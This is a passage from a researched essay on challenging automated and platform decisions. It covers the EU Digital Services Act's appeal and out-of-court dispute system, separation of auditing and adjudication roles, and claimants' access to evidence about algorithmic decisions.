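Meta set up the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that such boards make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify the company having so much power over public speech. For an individual user, the more immediate problem is that the board chooses a small number of cases and nobody has a right to be heard.

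### The chain for platform decisions in the EU

The Digital Services Act links an operator, an internal appeal, an outside body and a court for decisions about what an online platform does with a post or an account. Software makes or helps make many of these decisions.

If Instagram removes a user's photograph, Article 17 requires Meta to send her a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the rule it applied, whether it used automated means and how she can challenge the decision. The same duty applies when a platform demotes a post, cuts off advertising income or suspends an account.

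Article 20 lets her complain to the platform, free of charge, for at least six months after the decision. People who reported a post that the platform then left up can also complain. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint contains sufficient grounds, and it may not use software alone to decide complaints.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions through internal appeals and that platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million. No outside body corrects nearly as many mistakes. But the other 115 million or so decisions stood, and on some platforms the appeal gave the reviewer little information. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they disagreed or supply evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta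 to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta has now committed to adding a text box and letting users attach up to three files.

Under Article 21, the user can take her case to any certified dispute settlement body in the EU without finishing the internal appeal first. National regulators certify these bodies. To qualify, a body must be independent of platforms and users, have the necessary expertise, publish fair rules of procedure and not tie staff pay to the outcome. It normally has 90 days to decide. Both sides must "engage, in good faith" with the body, but its decision does not bind them. She can go to court at any stage.

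Eleven out-of-court dispute bodies were operating in the EU by September 2026, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. All are free for users, and the platform pays the body's fee.

### Appeals Centre Europe

The Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, has published detailed figures. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* describes it as an independent entity that began with a grant. The grant came from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, whose founding director, Thomas Hughes, is the Centre's chief executive. These ties are a reason to check the Centre's independence from Meta, though its rulings show no obvious favour. In cases where users had reported posts that platforms left up, the Centre disagreed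 with Instagram more often than with TikTok or YouTube.

When the Centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the post or, if the platform suspended an account, for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. It then judges whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions based on human rights. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour.

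Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. The Centre ruled by default in 7,378 of them (72 per cent). It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 and overturned the platform's decision in 59 per cent of those.

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Decided after reviewing the content | Platform overturned in reviewed cases |
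|---|---|---|---|
| To get an account back | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35 per cent |
| To get their own post back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52 per cent |
| To have someone else's post removed | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63 per cent |

The last group did best because the Centre can follow a link to a post that is still online, even if the platform doesn't cooperate. Users whose accounts the platform has closed depend on it to supply the evidence, and fewer than 3 per cent of them had their case reviewed by the end of March 2026.

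The 59 per cent does not measure the platforms' general error rate. About half of the reviewed cases concerned alleged hate speech that platforms had left up, and more than a third of the reviewed cases came from three campaigning organisations, which choose their examples carefully. The Centre sided with platforms in 69 per cent of the cases about misinformation left online, which is evidence against the suspicion that it rules for whoever complains.

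In November 2026 the Centre published figures for October 2025 to September 2026, a period that overlaps with the earlier one by six months. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) gives an overturn rate of 74 per cent in reviewed cases. According to The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*, the Centre disagreed with platforms in 86 per cent of 1,000 cases about suspected scams. Without those cases the rate would still be about 71 per cent, so they explain only a little of the increase.

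On the same figures, the platforms' cooperation seems to have improved less than the fall in default decisions implies. The Centre made more than 16,800 decisions, about 10,000 of them by default, so the default share fell from 72 to around 60 per cent. But it closed another 1,950 cases in the platform's favour after the platform replied that they fell outside Article 21. It decided nearly 5,000 cases after reviewing the content, and their share of all decisions rose only from 28 to just under 30 per cent.

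The starkest example is Google, which sent the Centre two of the more than 850 pieces of content it was asked for over the year. YouTube, which Google owns, "strongly" disputed the findings of an earlier critical report by the Centre on the ground that the Centre had not reviewed all the content, Columbia Gorge News reported, although YouTube had not sent the Centre any content at that point.

### Cases that platforms refuse to discuss

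Article 21 gives users a right to take disputes to an outside body, but much depends on who decides which disputes it covers. Like Article 20, it applies to decisions that a platform takes because a user's information is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. Platforms have therefore argued that some bans concern a user's "behaviour" rather than their information, so there is no dispute for an outside body to settle.

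The certified bodies' association published some of the refusal letters in ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026). One letter attributes a ban to rules on "account integrity and authenticity" without mentioning any post or the evidence for the ban. The bodies accept that some bans fall outside the law, such as one for logging in from a blocked device. But they argue that if a platform bans someone after several rule-breaking posts, the ban rests on those posts. This seems right, because otherwise a platform could avoid outside review of its most serious penalty by counting offences before imposing it.

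In another example, a platform removed a user's post about an election candidate on 26 November and restored it on 3 December, two days after the vote. When the user complained to an outside body, the platform replied that there was no dispute because the restriction had ended. Google makes a similar argument about a whole feature, maintaining that the Act does not cover comments on YouTube.

Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, which reproduces the Act's text, shows that Article 21 lets a platform refuse to engage if a dispute about the same information on the same grounds has already been resolved. It does not let the platform decide the limits of the law by sending a standard letter. The dispute settlement bodies earn a fee for each case, which gives them a reason to read Article 21 broadly, so a court or regulator will have to decide those limits.

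### Privacy and the cost of sending files

Platforms have a serious argument for limiting the personal data they share with dispute settlement bodies. CCIA's *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), from a trade association for technology companies, points out that the duty to engage in good faith does not specify what information a platform must hand over. EU data protection law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and limits it to what is necessary, so a platform that sends too much could break the law.

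The bodies reply that Article 21 itself provides the legal basis, because they cannot resolve a dispute without seeing what it is about. They also want the surrounding material, such as the thread and the video that a reported comment refers to, because without it they may mistake a joke or a quotation for an insult.

The privacy objection is strongest for that surrounding material, which other people wrote without expecting an outside body to read it. It is much weaker for a suspended account, where the user has asked the body to look at her own post, and most default decisions concern suspensions. In some of these cases the platforms said they could not find the post, even though the user had supplied the details they required. Eder, Russo and colleagues note in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms still struggle to track a moderation decision from start to finish.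 A company that cannot find the post behind a ban has the same problem as a benefits office that did not log the wage figure, and it should not have been able to write a proper statement of reasons either.

The platforms also complain about the cost. The law firm Freshfields explains that the platform pays the body's fee even when it wins, and the user has to contribute only if she clearly acted in bad faith. The Act limits the fee to a reasonable amount, but it is unclear what counts as reasonable. MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025) reports that a partnership including Google, Meta and TikTok warned of rising costs and opaque fees. Users choose the body, so one known for siding with platforms might lose customers. The ban on tying staff pay to outcomes does not remove that pressure on the organisation.

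### The experiment on fees

The legislators had started from a different design. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested outside dispute settlement in a laboratory. They were concerned that platforms remove too much lawful content, because the law may punish platforms for leaving illegal posts up and people whose posts are removed seldom object. Participants played a game that imitated content moderation, and the researchers added the option of taking a decision to an outside body whose ruling bound the platform. Sullivan and colleagues report that the platforms' decisions became more accurate.

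The result depended on who paid. A user had to put down a fee large enough to matter. If she won, the platform refunded the fee and paid the dispute body. If she lost, she forfeited the fee and the platform paid nothing. This could make platforms more careful. Suppose, for example, that two platforms each face 100 disputes and the body charges 100 per case. The careless platform loses 60 disputes and the careful one loses 20.

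| | Careless platform pays | Careful platform pays |
|---|---|---|
| Design in the experiment | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| System in use | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Under the current system, a careful platform saves money only if its better decisions lead fewer people to complain. Eder and colleagues expect that to happen, but the saving is indirect because users can also dispute correct decisions.

The fee also affects which users complain. Suppose that getting a post back is worth *V* to a user, the fee is *f* and her chance of winning is *p*. If she wins, she gains *V* and recovers the fee, and if she loses, she is out by *f*. On average, complaining is worthwhile if

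*pV* > (1 − *p*)*f*, or *p* > *f* ÷ (*V* + *f*).

Without a fee, she should complain if she has any chance of winning. With a fee of 10 and a post worth 40, she should complain only if that chance exceeds 20 per cent. The fee therefore discourages hopeless complaints without deterring most reasonable ones.

The Commission put this model into its 2020 draft law, but legislators changed it in two ways in the final Act. They made the rulings non-binding because they feared that private bodies would take over the work of courts, and they made the user's fee optional and nominal. Competition then removed the fee, since users have little reason to pay one body when another is free. Appeals Centre Europe announced a fee of five euros but never charged it. The Italian body dropped its ten-euro fee, and Hungary's regulator abolished a similar one in March 2026, when two other bodies were accepting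 disputes in Hungarian.

Sullivan and colleagues, who write from the platforms' own partnership, conclude that the system now rewards quantity over quality and call for an empirical study. Their criticism of the fee has some force, but restoring the fee alone could make things worse. If platforms comply with only a share *q* of the rulings they lose, winning is worth *qV* to the user on average, and the threshold becomes *f* ÷ (*qV* + *f*). In the example above, if platforms comply one time in eight, the threshold rises from 20 to 67 per cent, and someone with an even chance of winning would do better not to bring the dispute. The experiment tested the fee together with binding rulings, so its results offer little support for a fee without them.

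### How often platforms comply

The best figures on compliance come from User Rights, a certified body in Berlin. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work there, report that platforms handled content in line with its conclusions in 64.9 per cent of cases in 2025. The rate was close to 90 per cent at TikTok and about 13 per cent at Meta's platforms. These rates count compliance with rulings against the platform, but also cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform or the platform reversed its decision early in the proceedings.

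A stricter measure is how often complainants got what they wanted, which happened in 69 per cent of cases at TikTok, 53 per cent at LinkedIn and under 7 per cent at Meta's platforms. The same law applies to all three companies, so the differences come largely from how they choose to respond and the kinds of case they face.

Many successful complaints never reach a ruling. In 35.8 per cent of User Rights' completed cases, the platform corrected its decision after receiving the user's explanation. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 per cent at another. If a platform is willing to look again, an outside body can help just by forwarding an argument that the platform overlooked or did not ask for in its internal appeal.

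Appeals Centre Europe has less complete information, because platforms do not consistently report back. It knows of some successes, such as TikTok carrying out its ruling on a Romanian user's suspended account and Meta restoring a Czech photographer's picture in March 2026, about three months after the photographer complained. But it sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three campaigning organisations' complaints and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

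### When a user wins and the platform does nothing

In one of the Centre's cases, Meta had banned an Instagram account under its counterfeiting rules. The Centre disagreed with the ban because the account appeared to belong to a real shop in Italy that sold authentic goods. Meta could read the ruling and still leave the account closed.

The owner can sue. The ruling does not bind a court, but if it explains why the goods looked authentic, she can use that reasoning in her claim. If Meta had sent the Centre nothing, she would have a default decision showing only that Meta did not reply. Most people who win at the Centre have only a default decision, which, unlike a court's default judgment, they cannot have enforced. A platform that ignores the Centre's request therefore receives an unenforceable decision against it and pays the fee it would have paid anyway, while one that sends the post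 takes on extra work and may receive a detailed ruling against it.

She can also complain to Italy's regulator, which can pass the matter to Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters. Regulators can act against a platform that persistently fails to engage in good faith, but they are more likely to pursue a pattern of failures than a complaint about one shop's account. They can also be slow. The Commission opened its case on Meta's complaint system in April 2024 and made the company's commitments binding 31 months later, on 30 November 2026. Meta then had four more months to make the changes.

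Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, argues that non-binding rulings matter cumulatively. Article 35 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce the systemic risks they create, and it lists carrying out such rulings as one way to do so. If hundreds of rulings show that a platform leaves up racist posts, regulators and the platform's outside auditors have evidence of a wider failure. That could improve the platform for everybody, but it does not give individual users a remedy, such as reopening a closed account.

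Making every ruling binding would solve her problem, but in 39 per cent of the Centre's eligible disputes the complainant wanted someone else's post removed, and the person who wrote that post is not a party to the case. A binding ruling would let a private body, chosen by one side and paid by the other, have the post removed without hearing from its author. The legislators' fear about replacing the courts is most convincing in these cases, and much less so when a user only wants her own account back.

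The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* concludes that the system works but needs clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation. Outside researchers prepared the study, and the Commission published it on 13 November 2026. It identifies five problem areas: eligibility, the exchange of information, fees, how platforms tell users about the system, and how decisions are carried out. It does not assess whether any platform broke the law. Better cooperation would help where files get lost between departments, but it would not give a company that prefers to ignore rulings a reason to follow them.

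Publicity might push platforms to follow decisions that don't bind them. In consumer disputes, BEUC's *Key points on Alternative Dispute Resolution* (2025) supports a proposal that dispute bodies give the authorities the names of traders who systematically and unduly refuse to follow outcomes. The bodies that settle platform disputes under the Digital Services Act could do the same with their existing records, so regulators would not have to wait for individual users to complain. The European Commission could consider such changes in its evaluation of the Act, which it aims to finish by November 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

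A narrower change would make a ruling binding if the user wants her own account or post back and the platform has not sent the content. This would carry a risk, because the Centre upheld about 65 per cent of the suspensions it could review. If the same share held for 5,000 suspended accounts, automatic restoration would bring back about 3,250 that the platforms were right to close, including scammers' accounts. But a platform could prevent this in any given case by sending the content.

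## Whether the three roles should be held by separate bodies

The certified bodies that settle platform disputes are independent of the platforms, but Meta seldom follows their decisions. Platforms reversed nearly 50 million of their own decisions on internal appeal. The usual case for independent checking has to account for both facts.

1. An operator gains when its decisions stand.
2. A checker who shares that gain finds or reports fewer errors.
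3. A body outside the operator does not share the gain.
4. So outside bodies should audit the operator's system and decide challenges to it.

### What the operator gains

In the invented benefits office, 304 wrong decisions still stand after the appeals. They save the office 243,200 a month, so its managers have a reason to leave them uncorrected. The caseworker gains from them only if a manager rewards her for confirming flags.

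Some operators lose money when they make mistakes. A bank that turns down a reliable borrower loses the interest she would have paid, although it never learns whether she would have repaid the loan. The first premise is strongest where a refusal saves the operator money and the person cannot go elsewhere, as with public benefits, or where the operator earns more by refusing, as the vendors in the Medicare pilot do.

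### Whether a checker who shares the gain finds less

The Gujarat trial is the best evidence for the second premise, since false reports fell by about 80 per cent after plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors. But it counts against the third, because those auditors had worked for outside firms all along.

The platforms' reversals suggest a legal duty to review can overcome some of an operator's self-interest. They don't show how much, because a reversal rate leaves out the errors reviewers missed. If the invented office's own review had reversed 60 of the 200 appealed decisions, all correctly, its rate would match the platforms' 30 per cent. But the system had wrongly flagged 120 of those 200 people, so the review would have missed half of the errors.

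An auditor's independence can depend on its technology and evidence as well as on who pays it. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls and pays the auditor, how much technology the auditor's AI shares with the system it checks, and who could have altered the evidence. The lowest of the three is the audit's overall grade. An audit by a regulator-appointed auditor still gets 0 if the auditor uses the operator's own model to check the system's own account of events.

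They also calculated how often different auditors would find and report four faults that an AI purchasing system had missed. One is a duplicate invoice, much like the doubled wage.

| Auditor | Duplicate invoice | Average of the four faults |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same family of model as the system | 5.9 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| Outside firm, same family of model | 8.9 per cent | 29.2 per cent |
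| Internal team, different technology, tamper-evident records | 60.0 per cent | 55.8 per cent |
| Outside firm, different technology, tamper-evident records | 90.0 per cent | 83.7 per cent |

These figures come from assumptions, not from real audits. For instance, they assume that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds and an outside firm 90 per cent. Still, the internal team in the third row does better on average than the outside firm in the second unless it reports less than about 31 per cent of its findings. An office choosing between an outside auditor with the same model and an internal auditor with payslips should probably choose the internal one.

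### What outside bodies gain

A separate body can still have a stake in the outcome. The Medicare vendors are separate from the contractors that pay the claims, and that separation gave them a stake in refusals that the contractors do not have. Dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act earn a fee for each case, so they gain from complaints. Auditors want to be hired again, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats it as a serious conflict of interest for a firm to audit and advise the same clients.

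In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want private auditors to examine the leading AI developers, and they expect some of these problems. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, modeled on the board the United States created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

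A body does not share in the operator's gains if the operator does not choose or pay it and its income does not depend on what it decides. A state-funded tribunal meets these conditions, but most AI auditors do not.

### What separation costs

A separate body lacks the staff's knowledge of the system. For example, months before the first claimant goes to a tribunal, a caseworker in the hypothetical office may have noticed that the system has no field for back pay.

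Separate bodies can also each assume that another is dealing with a problem. Suppose the tribunal gives the back-pay claimant her money and closes the file. The auditor finds that one flag in five is wrong, which is within the limit, and passes the system. The office takes the pass as proof that nothing needs fixing, and nobody tells the provider. Although each has done its job, the system flags another claimant for the same reason the next month.

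Such gaps seem likely in AI auditing, where roles are often vague. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews published audits of whole AI systems, most of which are proposals. Over half do not explicitly name an auditor, and more than two-thirds divide the evaluation among several parties.

Checks on the parts of a system can miss a fault in the whole. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, simulates 200 AI components that approve or refuse credit. Two groups of applicants were equally creditworthy, but one had thin credit records, so the estimates for it were less certain, and each component marked applicants down for uncertainty. Each component was checked only for whether it treated applicants with the same final score alike. Every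 component passed every time, but the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41. When a monitor tracked that gap directly and could restrict the components, the gap stayed at 0.052. The monitor had perfect information, which no real bank has, but the example suggests that someone must be responsible for the overall result.

### Three lines in a bank

Banks divide risk management among three groups of their own staff, called the three lines of defence. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes the version associated with Australia's financial regulator. Business managers, the first line, must identify and control the risks they create. Specialist risk staff, the second line, set up the systems for measuring risk and challenge the managers' use of them. The third line assures the board each year that everyone has followed the risk framework,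 and reviews every three years whether the framework works.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues apply this to a bank's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The first line would be responsible for the agents, their permissions and the outcomes for customers. The second line would set risk policy and oversee any restriction of the agents. Internal audit would test the controls but not run them. This is a proposal that Santander does not claim to use.

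The model has a long record in banking and has sometimes failed conspicuously. Wells Fargo, an American bank, had risk and audit staff while its branch employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not requested. Its independent directors reported in 2017 that the retail division's risk officer answered to the head of that division, which gave the division power over the career of the person meant to challenge its risks.

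None of the three lines hears customers' appeals, so a bank could run all three well and still leave a borrower who is refused a loan with nowhere to send her payslips to contest the decision.

### Producers, verifiers and adjudicators

In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, engineers and product teams produce the evidence, such as logs and test results, and risk, audit and finance staff verify it. The adjudicating board then decides whether the system may run and whether it should get more money. This arrangement differs from the three lines in requiring the evidence to meet six conditions, including that an independent party could reproduce the analysis and that the evidence is still current.

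The scheme borrows from financial audit, but an outside firm audits a listed company's accounts, while every verifier here works for the organisation that runs the system. The framework also leaves out cases where an operator manipulates the evidence, which is when separating the roles matters most. The paper calls this omission a serious gap.

### Separation of powers among AI agents

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, uses the term "Logic Monopoly" for AI agents planning a task, carrying it out and judging the result, and proposes dividing these roles among three branches. One sets the terms of a task, another performs it within those terms, and a third checks the output before anyone relies on it. Disputes go to a "Judicial DAO", a decentralised organisation that runs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Ruan concedes that more work is needed to explain why every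 participant should accept that body's rulings.

In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), the adjudicators are explicitly people. Agents vote on rules and publish them as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that run as written. Ordinary software carries out the work, and a human panel can freeze an agent or penalise its owner, who has put down a deposit.

The panel must have at least five members, and preferably seven. Nobody linked to an agent in the case may sit on it, and no member may be the sole approver of more than two similar decisions in a row. A two-thirds majority can confiscate a member's deposit.

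Ruan and Zhang argue that these deposits make bribery irrational. If seven members each deposit a seventh of the value at stake, bribing five of them costs about 71 per cent of that value. But a briber who could take all of it would still profit. A 2 per cent fee and confiscated deposits fund the system, so if panel members are paid from that fund, they gain from punishing people. With the default settings, the fund would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, and this shortfall could strengthen the temptation to punish.

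Cases reach the panel through automatic alerts, statistical signs that agents are voting together, and the members' own inspection of the records. A person harmed by an agent has no obvious way to start a case.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) uses a similar split within one organisation. Agents propose actions, a fixed program decides whether the policies allow them, and another layer issues the permission. Two people must sign each policy, and the agents cannot edit it. These controls could stop an agent from acting on an error, but if the policy omits back pay, the program will approve stopping the payment.

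| Design | Who appoints and removes the checkers | Who pays them | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three lines of defence | Management, and usually the board for the head of audit | The bank | In wide use, though not tested for AI agents |
| Producers, verifiers and adjudicators | The organisation, which sets its own reporting lines | The organisation | Proposed |
| Ruan's three branches | Not settled for the body that hears disputes | Not settled for that body | Proposed, with a case study on paper |
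| AgentCity | Founders write the panel's rules, and a two-thirds vote penalises a member | Fees and confiscated deposits | Proposed, with experiments under way |

Even the AgentCity experiments will not test human adjudication, because they replace the panel with a fixed decision rule. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this rule will be more consistent than real people.

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, would instead let affected people help to decide whether an agent keeps running. Supporters and objectors pay into opposing funds, and the agent loses its computing power if net support falls too low. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its payments. Five supporters who pay 4 each therefore count for (5 × 2)² = 100, while one objector who pays 36 counts for 36. This formula favours many small payments over a few large ones, but people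 with back pay are so few that they would probably lose the vote. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme also recognise that a company may have no commercial reason to adopt the scheme, so a regulator might have to impose it.

### Partial separation

An organisation can employ a checker without having full control over her career. Under EU data protection law, many organisations must appoint a data protection officer. She reports to the highest level of management, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise her for doing her job.

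American inspectors general work inside federal agencies, know the agencies' systems and can demand their records, and they report to Congress as well as to agency heads. But they are vulnerable to removal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

The invented office could keep its own reviewers and assign appeals to them at random, so that a manager could not send awkward cases to the most compliant reviewer. Random assignment would also expose differences between reviewers. If one reversed 70 of 100 appeals and another reversed 34 of 100, the gap would almost certainly come from the reviewers and not the cases. If the office used AI reviewers, *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recommends choosing them from different operators and model families and recording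 each judgement before they see one another's.

An outside body could then recheck a random fifth of the decisions that the office upheld. In the invented month, the office upheld 96 of the 200 appealed decisions, and 24 of those 96 were wrong. Rechecking 19 of the 96 should find about five mistakes on average, for about a tenth of the work of hearing all 200 appeals again. The office's reviewers would still understand the system, and they would know that an outsider might check any decision they upheld.

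*Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for advanced AI, with several partly independent centres that watch one another and each have some power to act. But about 19 of the 24 people the office wrongly turned down would not be in the sample. They would still need a tribunal that the office can't choose, pay or dismiss, and that can order it to restart their payments.

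## Evidence: who can see what

A tribunal can order the invented benefits office to restart a payment, but it needs a reason. The woman with the doubled wage can bring her payslips, but the two wage filings, the score and the record of the caseworker's 21-second check are in the office's files. Her chances depend on which of these she or the tribunal can obtain, and on who loses if nobody can produce them.

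### Five kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | In the invented office | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Two filings of 1,900 for one month | The office used a wrong figure | Whether the figure changed the result |
| Output | Score 0.84, threshold 0.70 | How far the case was from a different result | Whether the score was right |
| Log of human and machine steps | Version 3.1, case open for 21 seconds | Which model ran and how long a person looked | What the person considered |
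| Decision logic | The fields, their weights and the threshold | The system ignores a rule, such as the one on back pay | Whether one person's data were right |
| Treatment of comparable people | Results for other claimants with duplicate filings | A fault or bias that affects many people | Whether one person's decision was right |

The kind of evidence a claimant needs depends on the mistake. The woman with the doubled wage needs her input data. The claimant with back pay has accurate data, so she needs the decision logic. A list of the model's fields would be enough, without the weights. A job applicant who suspects age discrimination can learn little from her own score until she sees how younger applicants with similar records fared.

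The next table gives the usual position. It varies by country and by sector.

| Kind of evidence | Affected person | Internal reviewer | Outside adjudicator | Auditor | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | Often, on request | Yes | If the operator sends the file | Yes, for sampled cases | Can order it |
| Output | The result, less often the score | Yes | If it is in the file | Yes | Can order it |
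| Log | Rarely | In part | On request | Yes | Can order it |
| Decision logic | A summary at most | Rarely | Rarely | Often, under a contract or a law | Can order it, often with secrecy terms |
| Comparable people | Almost never | Could look them up | Its own past cases | Yes | Can order it, mostly in discrimination cases |

In the European Union, data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which should include the two wage filings. For most of the other rows, the affected person has the strongest reason to look for an error but the least access to the evidence. A court can order disclosure, but usually only after someone has sued, and it cannot order an operator to produce a log the operator never kept.

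A software fault in the court service for England and Wales also caused evidence to disappear, or to look as if it had, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

### Stewart's 168 legal cases

In a study published in March 2026, Stewart tried to measure how much access to evidence matters. The study covers 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in areas such as jobs, housing, benefits, credit and policing. Of these, 120 had ended by the time of the study. Stewart counted a challenge as a success if it led to a judgment for the claimant, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

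| Claimant's access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (data, outputs, and the logic or comparable cases) | 45 | 6 | 88 per cent |
| Partial (outputs or overall patterns) | 56 | 2 | 97 per cent |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9 per cent |

Of the 109 with some access, 101 succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without it. That one was in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

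Stewart warns that these figures do not show that access causes success. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never sue. Claimants who obtain the records and find nothing wrong may drop the case before it counts as a loss. Judges may also order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. If strong claims always won, weak ones always lost and judges ordered disclosure only for strong claims, the table would look much the same even if access did not affect the outcome.

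Stewart's way of finding cases adds to the problem. One source was regulators' published enforcement actions, which are mostly cases the regulators won. Two of the 45 successes with full access are the 2019 judgments against the British Post Office over its faulty Horizon accounting system. The collection does not include the hundreds of people who had been convicted on Horizon evidence, most of whom had little access to the system's records.

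Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later. The two codings of access matched in 47 cases, which shows that Stewart was consistent but not that another coder would agree. A particular worry is the rule for borderline cases, under which Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and none if their claims stayed general. Well-prepared claimants are more likely to make specific claims and more likely to win, so the rule itself creates some of the link between access and winning.

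Some of the entries are doubtful too. The number of finished cases without access is 11 in the main results but 14 in the appendix, and in three of those 14 the claimants lost because the courts enforced arbitration agreements and would not hear their claims. The six losses with full access were all suits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these losses to a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, but the courts dismissed the suits on the written complaint, before the claimants could demand documents. Moving them to the bottom row would sharpen the contrast, at 1 in 17, but for a reason unrelated to evidence.

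The study does support the more modest conclusion that winning without evidence is rare among the cases people bring. It also hints that detailed explanations may not help claimants who have no evidence to test them. In four finished cases the organisation had given detailed reasons but the claimant had no such evidence, and all four claims failed.

### A right to rerun the system

Stewart proposes a right to test the system before going to court. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to ask for access. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her own case to the same version of the model and see the score for each, but not the model's workings. If a change that ought not to matter reversed the result, or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, she would have grounds for appeal and the organisation would have to justify the difference. If the organisation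 had not kept that version of the model, the adjudicator would presume in her favour.

Stewart gives the invented example of Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose job application scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and scores 0.71. The employer now has something specific to explain, though the result does not prove unlawful discrimination.

In the benefits office, the woman whose wage was counted twice could delete one filing and rerun the system, and her score would fall below 0.70. The rerun proves that the filing caused the flag, and her payslips prove that it is a duplicate. The claimant with back pay could remove the lump sum from her income, and her flag would also disappear. That would show that the system counted money the benefit rules disregard, even if she never learned which fields the system has. A person would still have to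 apply the rule to her case.

The most serious objection is that people would use the tests to learn how to cheat. Someone looking for a single threshold could find it without exploring every combination, so it is little protection that, as Stewart argues, 50 tests can explore less than 1 per cent of the possible combinations in a typical model. If a limit lies between 0 and 4,000, halving the range each time finds it to the nearest 10 in nine tests, because log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6. That does no harm when the limit is public, as with a benefit's income limit, but it would help a fraudster stay just under the threshold for a bank's alarm. People could also pool their tests, and the office's 2,000 flagged claimants would have 100,000 between them each month.

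For fraud detection, Stewart would therefore allow tests only through licensed representatives, possibly after a delay. The benefits office would surely say its system detects fraud, and claimants would answer that most overpayments are mistakes. A legislator would have to decide between them.

Operators could also cheat by giving smoother answers to test cases than to real ones, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less in emissions tests than on the road. Stewart proposes surprise inspections and penalties for this.

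Stewart expects testing to add a single-digit percentage to the cost of running a system, based on what existing schemes cost. American consumers file about 8 million credit-report disputes a year, at $5 to $10 each, and answering a European request for personal data costs €15 to €50. The estimate looks optimistic, because these schemes involve checking or copying records, not keeping old models in working order. If a provider hosts the model and retires each version after a few months, the operator may be unable to offer the test however much it spends.

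The trade-secret objection is weaker, since the person sees only test results. A rival with enough results could train a copy of a simple model, but 50 tests are unlikely to be enough. Operators can also show secret material only to a judge or regulator, who must then weigh secrecy against the person's rights, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

### The English presumption and the Horizon convictions

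When evidence is gone or the operator refuses to hand it over, the law decides who loses through the burden of proof, the duty to convince the adjudicator or lose the case. The certified bodies that settle platform disputes in the EU can rule for the user by default when the platform sends nothing, though the platform may ignore the ruling. Australia's Robodebt scheme instead demanded that people disprove debts that an automated calculation had assigned to them.

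Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this rule as more than two decades old. Until Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000, section 69 of a 1984 Act required anyone who relied on computer evidence to show that the system was working properly.

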